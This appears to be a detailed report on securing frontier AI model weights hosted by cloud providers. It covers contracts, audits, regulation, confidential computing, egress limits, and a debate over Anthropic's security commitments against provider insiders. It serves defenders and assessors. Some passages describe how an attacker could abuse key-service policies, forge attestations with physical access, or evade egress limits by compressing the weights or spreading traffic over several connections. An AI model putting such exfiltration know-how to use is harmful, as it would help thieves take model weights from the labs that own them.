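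CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires OpenAI's written approval, which can come by email, before CoreWeave subcontracts a core part of the service. CoreWeave can use its own affiliates without approval. It is responsible for what its subcontractors do. The filed copy of the contract redacts the subcontractors OpenAI had already approved. The Meta contract requires approval for subcontracting any part of the service and has no exception for affiliates.

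The stronger term names the sites where weights may be kept and bars moving them to any other site without the lab's consent. No lab's contract is publicly known to contain such a term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported that the machines in Anthropic's CoreWeave contract use Nvidia chips and are in the United States, and nothing more about the contract is publicly known.

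Anthropic's other contracts reveal even less about security. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus includes a chip lease, financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and two office leases, but no cloud services contract. Investors can look up the interest rate on Anthropic's chip notes, but not how quickly Amazon must report a break-in. Anthropic may well have negotiated strong security terms, but outsiders can't judge them without seeing them.

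### Who pays if the weights are stolen

Liability terms affect how much a provider could lose from poor security. Both CoreWeave contracts cap what the provider owes for failing to meet its security obligations, but the amounts are blacked out. The caps do not apply to breaches of confidentiality.

A theft of weights could look like a breach of security duties or a breach of confidentiality, and OpenAI seems better placed than Meta to claim uncapped damages for it. The Meta contract states that a breach of the sections on security and customer data does not count as a breach of confidentiality, so the cap on damages applies. The liability clause in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI has no such sentence, and it allows OpenAI to claim damages for data disclosed through a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI could therefore argue that the cap does not apply, though a court might disagree.

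### What audits and certificates examine

Labs and providers often cite independent audits as evidence of security. The three most common ones examine different things.

Accountants produce SOC 2 reports under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountant examines them against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report gives better evidence because the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months.

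The auditor for a SOC 2 report may use the "carve-out" method, which excludes a supplier's controls from the examination even if the supplier is important. As a result, a cloud provider's report may not cover guards employed by its landlord. The report also lists controls that customers must operate for the provider's controls to work. An assessor should read about both the excluded suppliers and the customer controls before relying on the auditor's opinion.

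ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, an organisation defines a scope, assesses its risks, chooses controls and explains any omissions from the standard's 93 reference controls. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. They show that the organisation manages security risks systematically, but it has considerable freedom to decide which risks to accept.

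Anthropic also reports a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which is easy to mistake for this one. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI systems, including their responsible development and use, so the certificate is weak evidence that a data centre can keep a spy away from the weights.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. At the High level, its traditional route requires about 400 controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue, an independent assessment and continuous monitoring. These requirements make FedRAMP the most demanding of the three. AWS GovCloud, RAND's example of a suitable network at SL3, has approval at the High level. But the approval covers particular services within a defined boundary, so approval for one cloud region doesn't extend to a new cluster of AI chips elsewhere.

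None of these audits shows that a system meets a RAND level. RAND defines its levels by the attacker the defences should stop, while the audits check whether controls exist and work as described. Auditors may commission an attempted break-in, but such tests usually last weeks and stay within agreed limits, far short of the year-long state operation that SL4 should stop. The audits also don't require measures specific to weights, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

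Failed audits are more informative than passed ones. A provider that cannot pass SOC 2 or ISO 27001 almost certainly falls short of SL3, but one that passes might be at SL3, SL2 or lower. To claim a level, a lab would need an assessment against RAND's measures at every site that holds the weights, plus tests by people about as skilled as the attacker.

### Whom the law holds answerable

The main laws on frontier AI put the duty to protect weights on the developer, including when the weights are in someone else's building.

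California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main security duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Labs had already published similar policies voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, had committed to security standards meant to protect weights from theft. SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

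SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with a weak framework. It requires developers to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

The law places no duties on a cloud provider for hosting another company's weights. Google has duties as a frontier developer, but only for its own models. A company such as CoreWeave, which only rents out machines, has no duties as a frontier developer. If CoreWeave's security failed, California would examine the lab's framework and whether the lab had followed it.

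The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (a category for the most capable models) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act calls this developer the "provider", which here means the lab, not the cloud company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

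The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for labs to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. That minimum is closest to RAND's SL3. Signatories must also keep a register of the devices and locations that hold the weights, and report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of them.

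Because the duty covers physical infrastructure, a lab that rents its data centres can meet it only with its provider's cooperation. A lab that signs the code needs its provider to disclose where the weights are and to report breaches well within five days. The code therefore gives labs a strong reason to negotiate the terms above, though it places no duty on the provider.

A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, does apply to cloud and data centre companies. It requires them to manage security risks and to send the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties protect the service as a whole and include no special standard for model weights.

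No US federal statute appears to set a security standard for privately held model weights. The Commerce Department came close to setting one in January 2025 with an export rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and attached security conditions to approvals for large data centre operators abroad. In May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

More general federal laws still apply. Trade secret law lets a lab sue anyone who steals its weights, including an insider at the cloud provider, but only if the lab took reasonable measures to keep them secret. A 2023 securities rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule covers CoreWeave and the parent companies of the three large clouds, and it has covered Anthropic since its shares began trading in November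 2026. But each company judges materiality for itself, and the theft of a lab's weights could be material to the lab without being material to Amazon.

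## Limiting what the cloud provider can reach

A provider insider is an employee or contractor of the cloud provider with physical or administrative access to the machines. Contract terms let a lab claim damages after an insider copies its weights, while technical controls can make the copying harder, even on machines the lab does not own. The weights need separate protection in storage, while crossing the network, and in the chips' memory. A lab can also limit how fast data leaves a site and require two people to approve access.

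### Encryption in storage and who holds the keys

A lab can encrypt its weights before putting them in a provider's storage. Anyone who then copies the files or steals a disk cannot read the weights without the key, so the protection depends on who can use the key.

Large cloud customers commonly use two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a key management service, which unlocks the data key only for the people and programs its policy allows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the lab and a security company now called Irregular, compares three places to run this service:

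- **The provider's own key service.** This is the most convenient option, because the service already works with the provider's other security features.
- **A machine the lab controls**, possibly at another cloud provider. The lab has to build and protect the service itself, and the traffic between the two sites crosses an outside network.
- **The protected area of the machine that runs the model.** The key never leaves this area. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively demand this option, but it is hard to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage.

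The weak point of a provider's key service is its policy. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over a lab's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights, edits the policy and has the service decrypt them, all without needing to see the master key. The provider could also get around the policy, since it runs the service that enforces it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that a lab has no assurance that the provider cannot reach the weights if the provider runs the key service. If the lab runs the service elsewhere, the provider holds the encrypted weights without the means to decrypt them.

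The paper also recommends logging every decryption. For especially risky models, it suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A lab should avoid protecting many copies with one key, because a single compromise would expose them all. When the lab retires a program because of a security flaw, it must also revoke that program's access to the key, or an attacker could run the flawed version to reach the weights.

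A thief can keep stolen encrypted files and read them later if the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Encryption also doesn't protect copies the lab forgot to encrypt, such as a backup or a snapshot saved during training.

### Encryption between machines

Weights move from storage to a server, from the server's main processor (CPU) to its AI chips, and from one site to another. Standard network encryption can protect the transfers from storage and between sites. The links between chips are harder to protect because they carry far more data, and the hardware has to encrypt it without slowing the model down.

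The links between chips matter because a frontier model is too large for one chip. While the model answers questions, its chips mainly exchange intermediate results. In many training setups, they also exchange pieces of the weights at every step, so someone who could read that traffic could collect the model's weights.

In a post republished as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*, AWS says that all externally accessible links between devices in AI infrastructure must be encrypted. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can encrypt traffic between the GPUs that share a model. Google says the machines in Private AI Compute, its service for processing users' private data, verify each other before exchanging data and encrypt the traffic between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left links between AI chips out of their paper, so a lab that followed the design would still have to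 secure them.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data, would remove the chips' need for unencrypted weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for models of this size. Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The chip decrypts the weights, but only inside an area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. In the paper's design, the process works roughly as follows:

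1. **Prepare the program.** The lab and the provider agree on a program that loads the weights, runs the model and returns its answers. Both inspect the source code. One of them builds the program, and the other repeats the build and compares the results, because whoever builds it alone could add a hidden way to copy data out. They record a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished program.
2. **Isolate the memory.** The provider's server starts the program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware prevents other software from reading this memory, including the operating system and the provider's virtualisation software. It also turns off debugging tools that could reveal what the program is doing.
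3. **Produce an attestation.** The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software that is running. It puts the fingerprint in a document with a new, temporary public key and signs the document.
4. **Release the key.** The lab's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it encrypts the data key so that only the program in the protected area can open it, and sends it there.
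5. **Decrypt the weights.** The program copies in the encrypted weights, decrypts them inside the protected area and starts the model. The provider's staff can still switch off the server, but their normal administrative tools can't read the weights.

A mistake at any step can undo the protection. For example, a key service that accepts a program running in debugging mode may release the key to it even though an attacker can read the program's memory. A bug in the approved program is also dangerous, because attestation confirms which program is running but doesn't establish that it is safe.

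The protected area has to include the AI chips as well as the CPU. Some AI chips have their own isolation and attestation, and receive the weights encrypted. If a chip lacks these features, a protected program on the CPU can take exclusive control of it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this fallback is not fully secure, because the weights travel from the CPU to the chip unencrypted.

The protection also depends on who controls the key that signs the attestation. Intel, AMD and Nvidia control the keys for their own chips, and they are separate companies from the cloud provider. AWS designs its own security hardware and signs its own attestations, so a lab that checks one is trusting AWS to report honestly on its own systems. This can still protect the weights from a rogue technician, but it offers little protection if AWS itself decides, or is forced, to cheat.

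Customers can have an outside party check the attestation evidence. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes an Intel attestation service that Google's customers can use instead of relying on Google alone. An independent checker makes it harder for the provider to approve a bad machine, though the customer must still trust the chip that produced the evidence.

Confidential computing could be especially useful for managed model services such as Amazon Bedrock, where the lab cannot enter the environment that runs its model. If the lab held the key to its weights and released it only after checking an attestation, it would keep some control over where they could run. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether Claude on Bedrock works this way.

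### What current chips support

The four families of AI chip that Anthropic uses offer different levels of protection. The table shows these levels as of early December 2026. It is based on company statements and elsiejang1's survey of the chips, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, which predates the newest TPU.

| Hardware | Protection from the provider's administrators | Protection on the AI chip itself | Available to rent? |
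|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro (the system under AWS's modern servers) | Built in, according to AWS | Depends on the AI chip | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium | Through Nitro | No documented memory encryption | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | Yes, in confidential mode | Isolation and attestation; memory not encrypted | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes, in confidential mode | Isolation and attestation, plus encrypted links between GPUs | Yes, but confidential mode depends on the provider |
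| Google Trillium and Ironwood TPUs | Cannot join Google's confidential virtual machines | Some security features; no documented memory encryption | Yes |
| Google TPU 8tx | Yes, according to Google and AMD | Isolation while running; details unpublished | Announced, not yet generally available |
| AMD Instinct | Through the protected area on an AMD CPU | No protected area of its own | Yes, but protection depends on the provider |

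**AWS Nitro** combines custom cards, a security chip and a small piece of virtualisation software. Wilson (2026), an Amazon engineer, says in the presentation *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that nobody can log in to the underlying servers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. AWS includes these restrictions in its service terms. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and, according to Wilson, affirmed all of AWS's claims about it.

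In 2025, AWS added attestation for ordinary virtual machines, which lets customers check the software on a machine before they release a key to it. In 2026, it introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the virtualisation software that keeps virtual machines apart, along with a computer-checked proof of about 330,000 lines. The proof is strong evidence that this code does not let information pass improperly between virtual machines. It does not cover the rest of the system or tampering with the hardware by a technician.

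**Amazon's Trainium** chips run inside Nitro servers. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that no Amazon employee can access data that customers send to these chips. The survey found no public documentation of memory encryption on Trainium comparable to Nvidia's protections. A lab that uses Trainium therefore depends for protection on the server around the chip and on Amazon, which designs both.

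Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. Nvidia shipped the feature in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. The H100 protects its own memory with access rules rather than encryption. Some technical data about communications remains readable, and the timing of memory transfers could leak information. The H100's successor, Blackwell, adds encryption between GPUs.

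The H100's confidential mode also does not support large-scale training, and Blackwell only begins to address this. Training sites hold the newest weights, so the most valuable copies may get the least protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside a protected area or hardening the training machines and destroying the unencrypted weights once the finished model is encrypted. The second option still leaves the weights exposed to the provider for the whole training run.

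**Google's TPUs** are changing fastest. On November 9, 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it is the first cloud TPU system with confidential computing enforced by hardware. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that the system uses AMD processors to extend a protected area to the TPUs. The system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before allowing access to protected memory. According to AMD, weights stay encrypted in the server's main memory and in transit, and the hardware isolates the TPU while it runs.

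Labs can't yet rely on the TPU 8tx. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it as "coming soon" and says it suits confidential inference and small-scale training. TechRadar notes that key security details are still unpublished. Google also plans to let selected customers install the system in their own data centres and presents it as a way to reduce the risk from people who operate third-party buildings.

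Google already protects its own Private AI Compute service better than the older TPUs it rents out. Only approved software runs on the service's TPUs, administrators cannot get into the running programs, and Google says it hardened the machines against physical theft of data. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the service, including its hardened TPUs, but excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform that the service also uses. A lab therefore can't treat the review as a test of everything in the TPU 8tx.

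A lab could keep its most sensitive weights on the best-protected chips, but this becomes harder as it adds suppliers. If a model runs on several types of chip, its weights are only as safe as the least protected copy.

### How much speed confidential computing costs

Published figures suggest that confidential computing only slightly slows a model's answers. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, measured less than 1 percent extra delay on an Nvidia H100. That low figure depended on using a large model, with about 32 billion parameters, and long inputs, of about 8,000 tokens. The software was an unaudited research prototype. Google claims a "near-zero" penalty for the TPU 8tx. AWS says that Nitro's protection is always on and requires no changes to the customer's code.

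None of these figures covers a frontier model spread over many chips or a large training run. Both involve far more traffic between chips, so encrypting that traffic could slow them more. A lab that cites speed as a reason not to use confidential computing should be able to show measurements from its own systems.

### Anthropic's design and systems in use

In their June 2025 paper, Anthropic and Pattern Labs assume that an attacker controls everything outside the protected area, including the provider's servers, network and storage. This is the right starting point for a lab worried about provider insiders. The paper covers only finished models that answer requests, not training, fine-tuning or backups.

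The paper describes a design and does not say that Claude runs on it. In its announcement, Irregular called confidential computing an emerging way to secure weights. As of early December 2026, Anthropic appears not to have announced a production system based on the design. It could be using parts of the design without saying so, but the paper is not evidence of protection at any particular site. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, predicts with about 70 percent confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

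Other companies have put similar systems into use, mainly to protect users' data:

- Cohere, a Canadian standalone lab, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the service is meant to keep customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud provider.
- Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres in June 2026, with help from Intel and Nvidia, according to Google Cloud (2026).
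- Amazon built a newer engine for Bedrock, called Mantle. A post republished as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that the parts handling model weights produce signed attestations.

These systems show that confidential computing works in commercial services. The same isolation can protect weights, because the model and the user's data are in the same protected memory. But a promise that nobody can read customers' prompts does not automatically cover the stored weights or the keys that decrypt them. Cohere's *Security Model* says that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the server's memory.

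### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights take up terabytes, while a text answer takes up a few kilobytes, so a well-chosen limit can let customers' answers through and still slow down copying of the model.

Limiting how fast data can leave a site gives the lab more time to notice a theft of model weights and cut the connection. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the site can send out at most 1 megabyte a second. A thief who used the entire allowance would need about 23 days to copy them. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, the same transfer would take about 27 minutes.

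The margin shrinks if the thief compresses the weights, since a copy a quarter of the size would take about six days. It also shrinks if the limit applies to each connection rather than to the whole site, because ten connections at 1 megabyte a second would carry the full 2 terabytes in a little over two days. A patient thief could also stay well below the limit for months, so the lab should track the total data sent to each destination as well as the speed.

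The limit also has to leave room for normal work. One megabyte holds roughly 250,000 tokens of English text, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second would be workable for many sites but too low for the busiest ones, especially if the model produces images or large files. Labs also need to move whole models at times, for instance to start serving a new one from another region. A lab that cannot wait 23 days needs an exception for such transfers, and a thief might use any exception to take the weights.

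Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the stricter safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes the company's own limits. Anthropic called them "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other security measures. It expected the permitted rates to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights undetected. Setting up the limits had already forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Among other improvements, it planned to reduce exceptions to its security controls. The report gives no speeds, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for Claude.

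An egress limit helps much less against the provider, which usually runs the site's network and may run the equipment that enforces the limit. An insider who administers that equipment might be able to raise the limit, send data by another route or interfere with the logs the lab relies on to detect a theft. The limit also does not stop someone from physically removing the storage media. Encryption protects the weights on those media only if the provider cannot also get the key.

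A lab could reduce this weakness by using equipment it owns and monitors to enforce the limit. RAND's physical bandwidth limits at SL4 go further, because changing them would take physical work at the site, not just a new software setting. Anthropic says in its report that it may eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and describes egress limits as a step in that direction.

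### Approval by two people

Anthropic also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to its weights when the employee requests it. The employee must identify themselves with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. According to Anthropic, this makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights and gives the people monitoring for attacks less activity to check.

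The lab's two-person rule should also cover actions that give access indirectly. Someone who can edit the key management service's policy can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights, and someone who can approve new software for the protected area may be able to add a way to copy them out. If one administrator can make such changes alone, the rule has a gap, even if everyone follows the procedure for ordinary requests.

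Anthropic's approval system applies to its own employees, so a technician at AWS or SpaceX who opens a server does not go through it. Anthropic says in its report that third-party partners must have equivalent controls, including reviews of code changes by more than one person, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval of access to deployed models. It doesn't name the partners or say how it checks their controls. Whether such measures satisfy the lab's public commitments depends on the exact wording of those commitments.

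The equivalent in a provider's data centre would be a rule that nobody works alone on the machines holding the weights and that nobody can grant themselves access. The rule works only if the people working together are unlikely to cooperate in a theft, so pairing a technician from the provider with one from the lab offers more protection than pairing two who report to the same manager.

### Physical access and the chip makers' reply

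The biggest weakness in this approach is that the provider has physical access to the hardware. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat confidential computing protections in Intel and AMD processors. Some of the attacks also let the attacker forge attestations, including for machines with Nvidia GPUs. A forged attestation could cause a lab's key service to send the key to an unprotected machine.

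The chip makers replied that such attacks fall outside their stated threat model, the list of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. They designed these features mainly to protect data from other software on the machine, including the cloud provider's, and they expect the data centre's operator to control who can touch the hardware. This is reasonable for most customers, who trust their provider to guard the building, but it does not help a lab that wants protection from the people inside it.

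RAND had noticed the problem by 2024. Its experts strongly supported confidential computing, and its SL4 requirements include protection against physical attacks. But as elsiejang1 points out, RAND noted that GPUs did not then offer this protection, citing Nvidia's documentation for the H100. A lab therefore can't show that it has reached SL4 just by turning on confidential mode.

The industry's definition of confidential computing may also require less protection than labs need. The aim is to make attacks by a machine's operator too expensive or impractical to be worthwhile, which may be enough for ordinary business data. But the weights of a frontier model can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so an attack too expensive to be worthwhile against a hospital's records could be worthwhile against a lab.

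According to Wilson, AWS's own Nitro security chip provides some protection against physical attacks, and Google makes a similar claim for its hardened TPUs in Private AI Compute. These defences could stop a technician acting alone, but they offer less assurance against the company that designed them. A lab should ask which physical attacks outside experts have tried, especially for the TPU 8tx, because it relies on AMD's processors.

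Confidential computing is still worth using, because without it many administrators might be able to read the weights remotely. When it is in place, an insider would generally need an unpatched flaw or physical access to the right machine, and getting that access exposes them to guards, cameras and colleagues. The lab can also refuse attestations from any machine that is not on its list of servers at known sites, which makes a false attestation harder to use elsewhere. These measures reduce the number of people the lab has to trust, but it still has to trust whoever controls the building.

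### What to ask for and what counts as evidence

An assessor should ask for evidence about each site, because a control that works on one provider's chips may be missing on another's. A provider's public description of a control shows what the provider intends to do. Contract terms make that intention enforceable, and configuration records, logs and outside tests show whether the control is in use and works.

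| Ask for | Good evidence | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of every stored copy, including backups and training snapshots | A full list of copies, with the key that protects each one | A statement that data is "encrypted at rest" |
| Keys that the provider cannot use | The key service's location, its current policy and a list of everyone who can change it | A key service in the lab's name that the provider runs |
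| Encryption between AI chips and between servers | Configuration records and test results for the hardware at that site | Encryption of the site's internet connection |
| Confidential computing for running models | Recent attestations, and tests showing that the key service rejects unapproved software and unknown machines | A chip that supports the feature |
| An egress limit for the whole site | The speed, the size of the weights, a list of exceptions, and a test transfer that set off an alarm | A limit that the provider can change without the lab's knowledge |
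| Approval by two people | Logs of approved and refused requests, including changes to key policies and software | A written policy that covers only the lab's employees |
| Protection against physical tampering | An outside test with physical access to the same hardware, plus independent records of who entered the site | A certificate or threat model that excludes physical attacks |

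## Testing a lab's security promises against its provider's staff

Labs publish policies on how well they will protect their weights. These usually cover the whole company, but the controls differ from site to site. An assessor can test a promise by identifying the attackers it covers, checking whether they include provider insiders, and then looking for evidence at the provider's sites. Anthropic is a good test case because it once published a specific list of attackers, and its staff later argued in public about what the list meant.

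### Four ways to attack through the provider

People at or behind a cloud provider can threaten a lab's weights in several ways, and a promise may cover only some of them:

- **A technician acting alone** copies the weights to sell them or out of a grudge.
- **A team acting on the provider's orders** takes the weights to help the provider's own models.
- **An outside criminal** breaks into the provider's systems or takes over an employee's account.
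- **A government** recruits the provider's staff or forces the company to cooperate.

The evidence a lab needs depends on the threat. Background checks and a ban on working alone make theft harder for a lone technician, but they do little against a team acting on the provider's orders, because the provider runs the checks. A promise to keep out criminals should hold whether they get in through the lab's systems or the provider's, so the lab needs evidence about the provider's security even if it promises nothing about the provider's own staff.

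### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, described a set of protections called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. The standard was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". ASL-3 is Anthropic's own term and, despite the similar name, covers different attackers from RAND's SL3.

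The policy placed these attackers in scope:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups and terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees, with an exception in a footnote
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

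The footnote on employees excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised controls against insiders without such access. Before May 14, 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision in its published history of the policy. The change came eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

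The policy never said whether a technician at Amazon counted as an insider, a member of a corporate espionage team or neither.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, raised this problem in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. His argument runs as follows:

1. A lab's weights are no safer than the security of the companies that host them.
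2. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, including those at Google, Amazon and Microsoft.
3. Those companies ran Claude in many of their ordinary data centres.
4. With support from a senior executive, an espionage team at one of them could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, for example, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
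5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
6. Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

Habryka complained that Anthropic's practice did not match its policy. He did not consider its choice especially reckless, and he thought its security commitments had been unrealistically ambitious from the start.

The third premise is well supported for Amazon and Google, but the support was weaker for Microsoft at the time. This does not affect the conclusion, because the premise has to hold for only one provider.

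### Are weights no safer than the provider?

The first premise follows from RAND's point that an attacker usually needs only one undefended route, so strong defences at the lab cannot make up for poor security at its cloud provider.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's own systems and two of its providers each have a 2 percent chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year, and a third provider has a 6 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.94), or about 11.5 percent. Removing all risk from the lab's own systems would only lower it to about 9.7 percent, because the providers' risks, including the 6 percent at the weakest one, would remain.

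The lab can, however, reduce the risk at the provider's sites by using confidential computing and storing the encryption keys elsewhere. The premise therefore holds for the security around the lab's own machines, which may be better or worse than the provider's general reputation suggests.

### Did the promise cover a provider's espionage team?

The second premise depends on two exceptions in the policy.

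The first exception covers about ten very capable non-state groups. Habryka argued that it did not apply, because a provider's team could reach machines in its own building without a government's backing or a zero-day. He added that if Google and Amazon were among these groups, so many other organisations would qualify that the total could not stay near ten.

His reading is reasonable, but the wording allows another. The policy described these groups by their resources and capabilities, not by the method they would use in a particular theft. Google has more money than many states and employs researchers who look for zero-days, so it could fall under the exception even if its team walked up to the machine. Anthropic does not appear to have relied on this exception in its public replies.

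Most of the argument was about the other exception, for sophisticated insiders. A commenter named Holden, apparently Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that this exception put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He thought it natural to group together everyone with authorised access, because defending against them raises similar problems. He also cited a definition of insider threats from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support him.

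Habryka thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the broader definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100. Holden doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and expected most people covered by the exception to work at Anthropic.

The wording supports Habryka's reading. The footnote was attached to the words "internal employees". In the changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. A separate clause on third-party environments required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's systems. If Anthropic had meant to exclude the partner's staff, this clause would have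 been an obvious place to say so.

Later in the discussion, Holden said he had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights. The footnote instead refers to access to systems that process the weights, and he said that even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy used that wording. A data centre technician may be able to reach the machines without having permission to use the weights. On Holden's reading, that technician would not be a sophisticated insider, so the exception would not apply.

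### Could a provider steal the weights, and would it try?

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three providers had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

Holden doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve a theft unless AI became far more capable. The provider would also be committing a crime against a major customer. Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely, but compared it to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which a large company took a risk that looked irrational from outside.

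The likelihood of an attack matters less for judging Anthropic's promise than for judging the danger. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, without limiting this to teams likely to attack. It could have said so if it had meant to rely on its providers' good behaviour.

The weakest part of Habryka's argument is the claim that a team with physical access could easily extract the weights. He inferred it partly from the confidential computing paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, which recommends many measures that he said were not standard in data centres. He took the publication of those recommendations in 2025 as a sign that Anthropic's providers did not yet follow them all. This evidence is indirect, since Anthropic could have arranged stronger protection privately.

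A commenter objected, citing the limits that AWS's Nitro system places on AWS staff. These limits are less convincing against a team that can take the hardware apart than against a remote administrator, though nobody appears to have shown publicly that such a team could extract Claude from an AWS machine. Successful academic attacks on other confidential computing hardware make the claim plausible but do not prove it for every site.

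### What Anthropic's replies settled

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. When Habryka followed up by email, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

The two answers are compatible, but neither gives much assurance about provider insiders. Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard doesn't cover them. An assessor who hears that a lab makes "no exceptions" for the cloud should therefore ask whether the standard covers the provider's staff.

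Habryka's conclusion is plausible but unproven. The policy probably covered a provider's espionage team, unless the provider fell under the exception for ten very capable groups. Whether Anthropic failed to protect against such a team depends on technical arrangements that neither it nor its providers have published.

Whether Habryka or Holden was right about the word "insiders", outsiders had no assurance that the weights were protected from a provider's staff. If Habryka was right, Anthropic had promised that protection without publishing evidence that it was keeping the promise, and if Holden was right, it had never made the promise.

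Habryka's preferred fix was to add an explicit exception for major computing providers to the policy. As alternatives, he suggested replacing the word "insider" or defining it clearly. Holden said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also said the episode had made him doubt that a policy should go into so much detail.

### How the promise changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the rewrite did not settle who counts as an insider. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, no longer lists the attackers that Anthropic's security should stop. Anthropic says it found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about its risks.

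Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only in the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, where it applies to models that could replace rare experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

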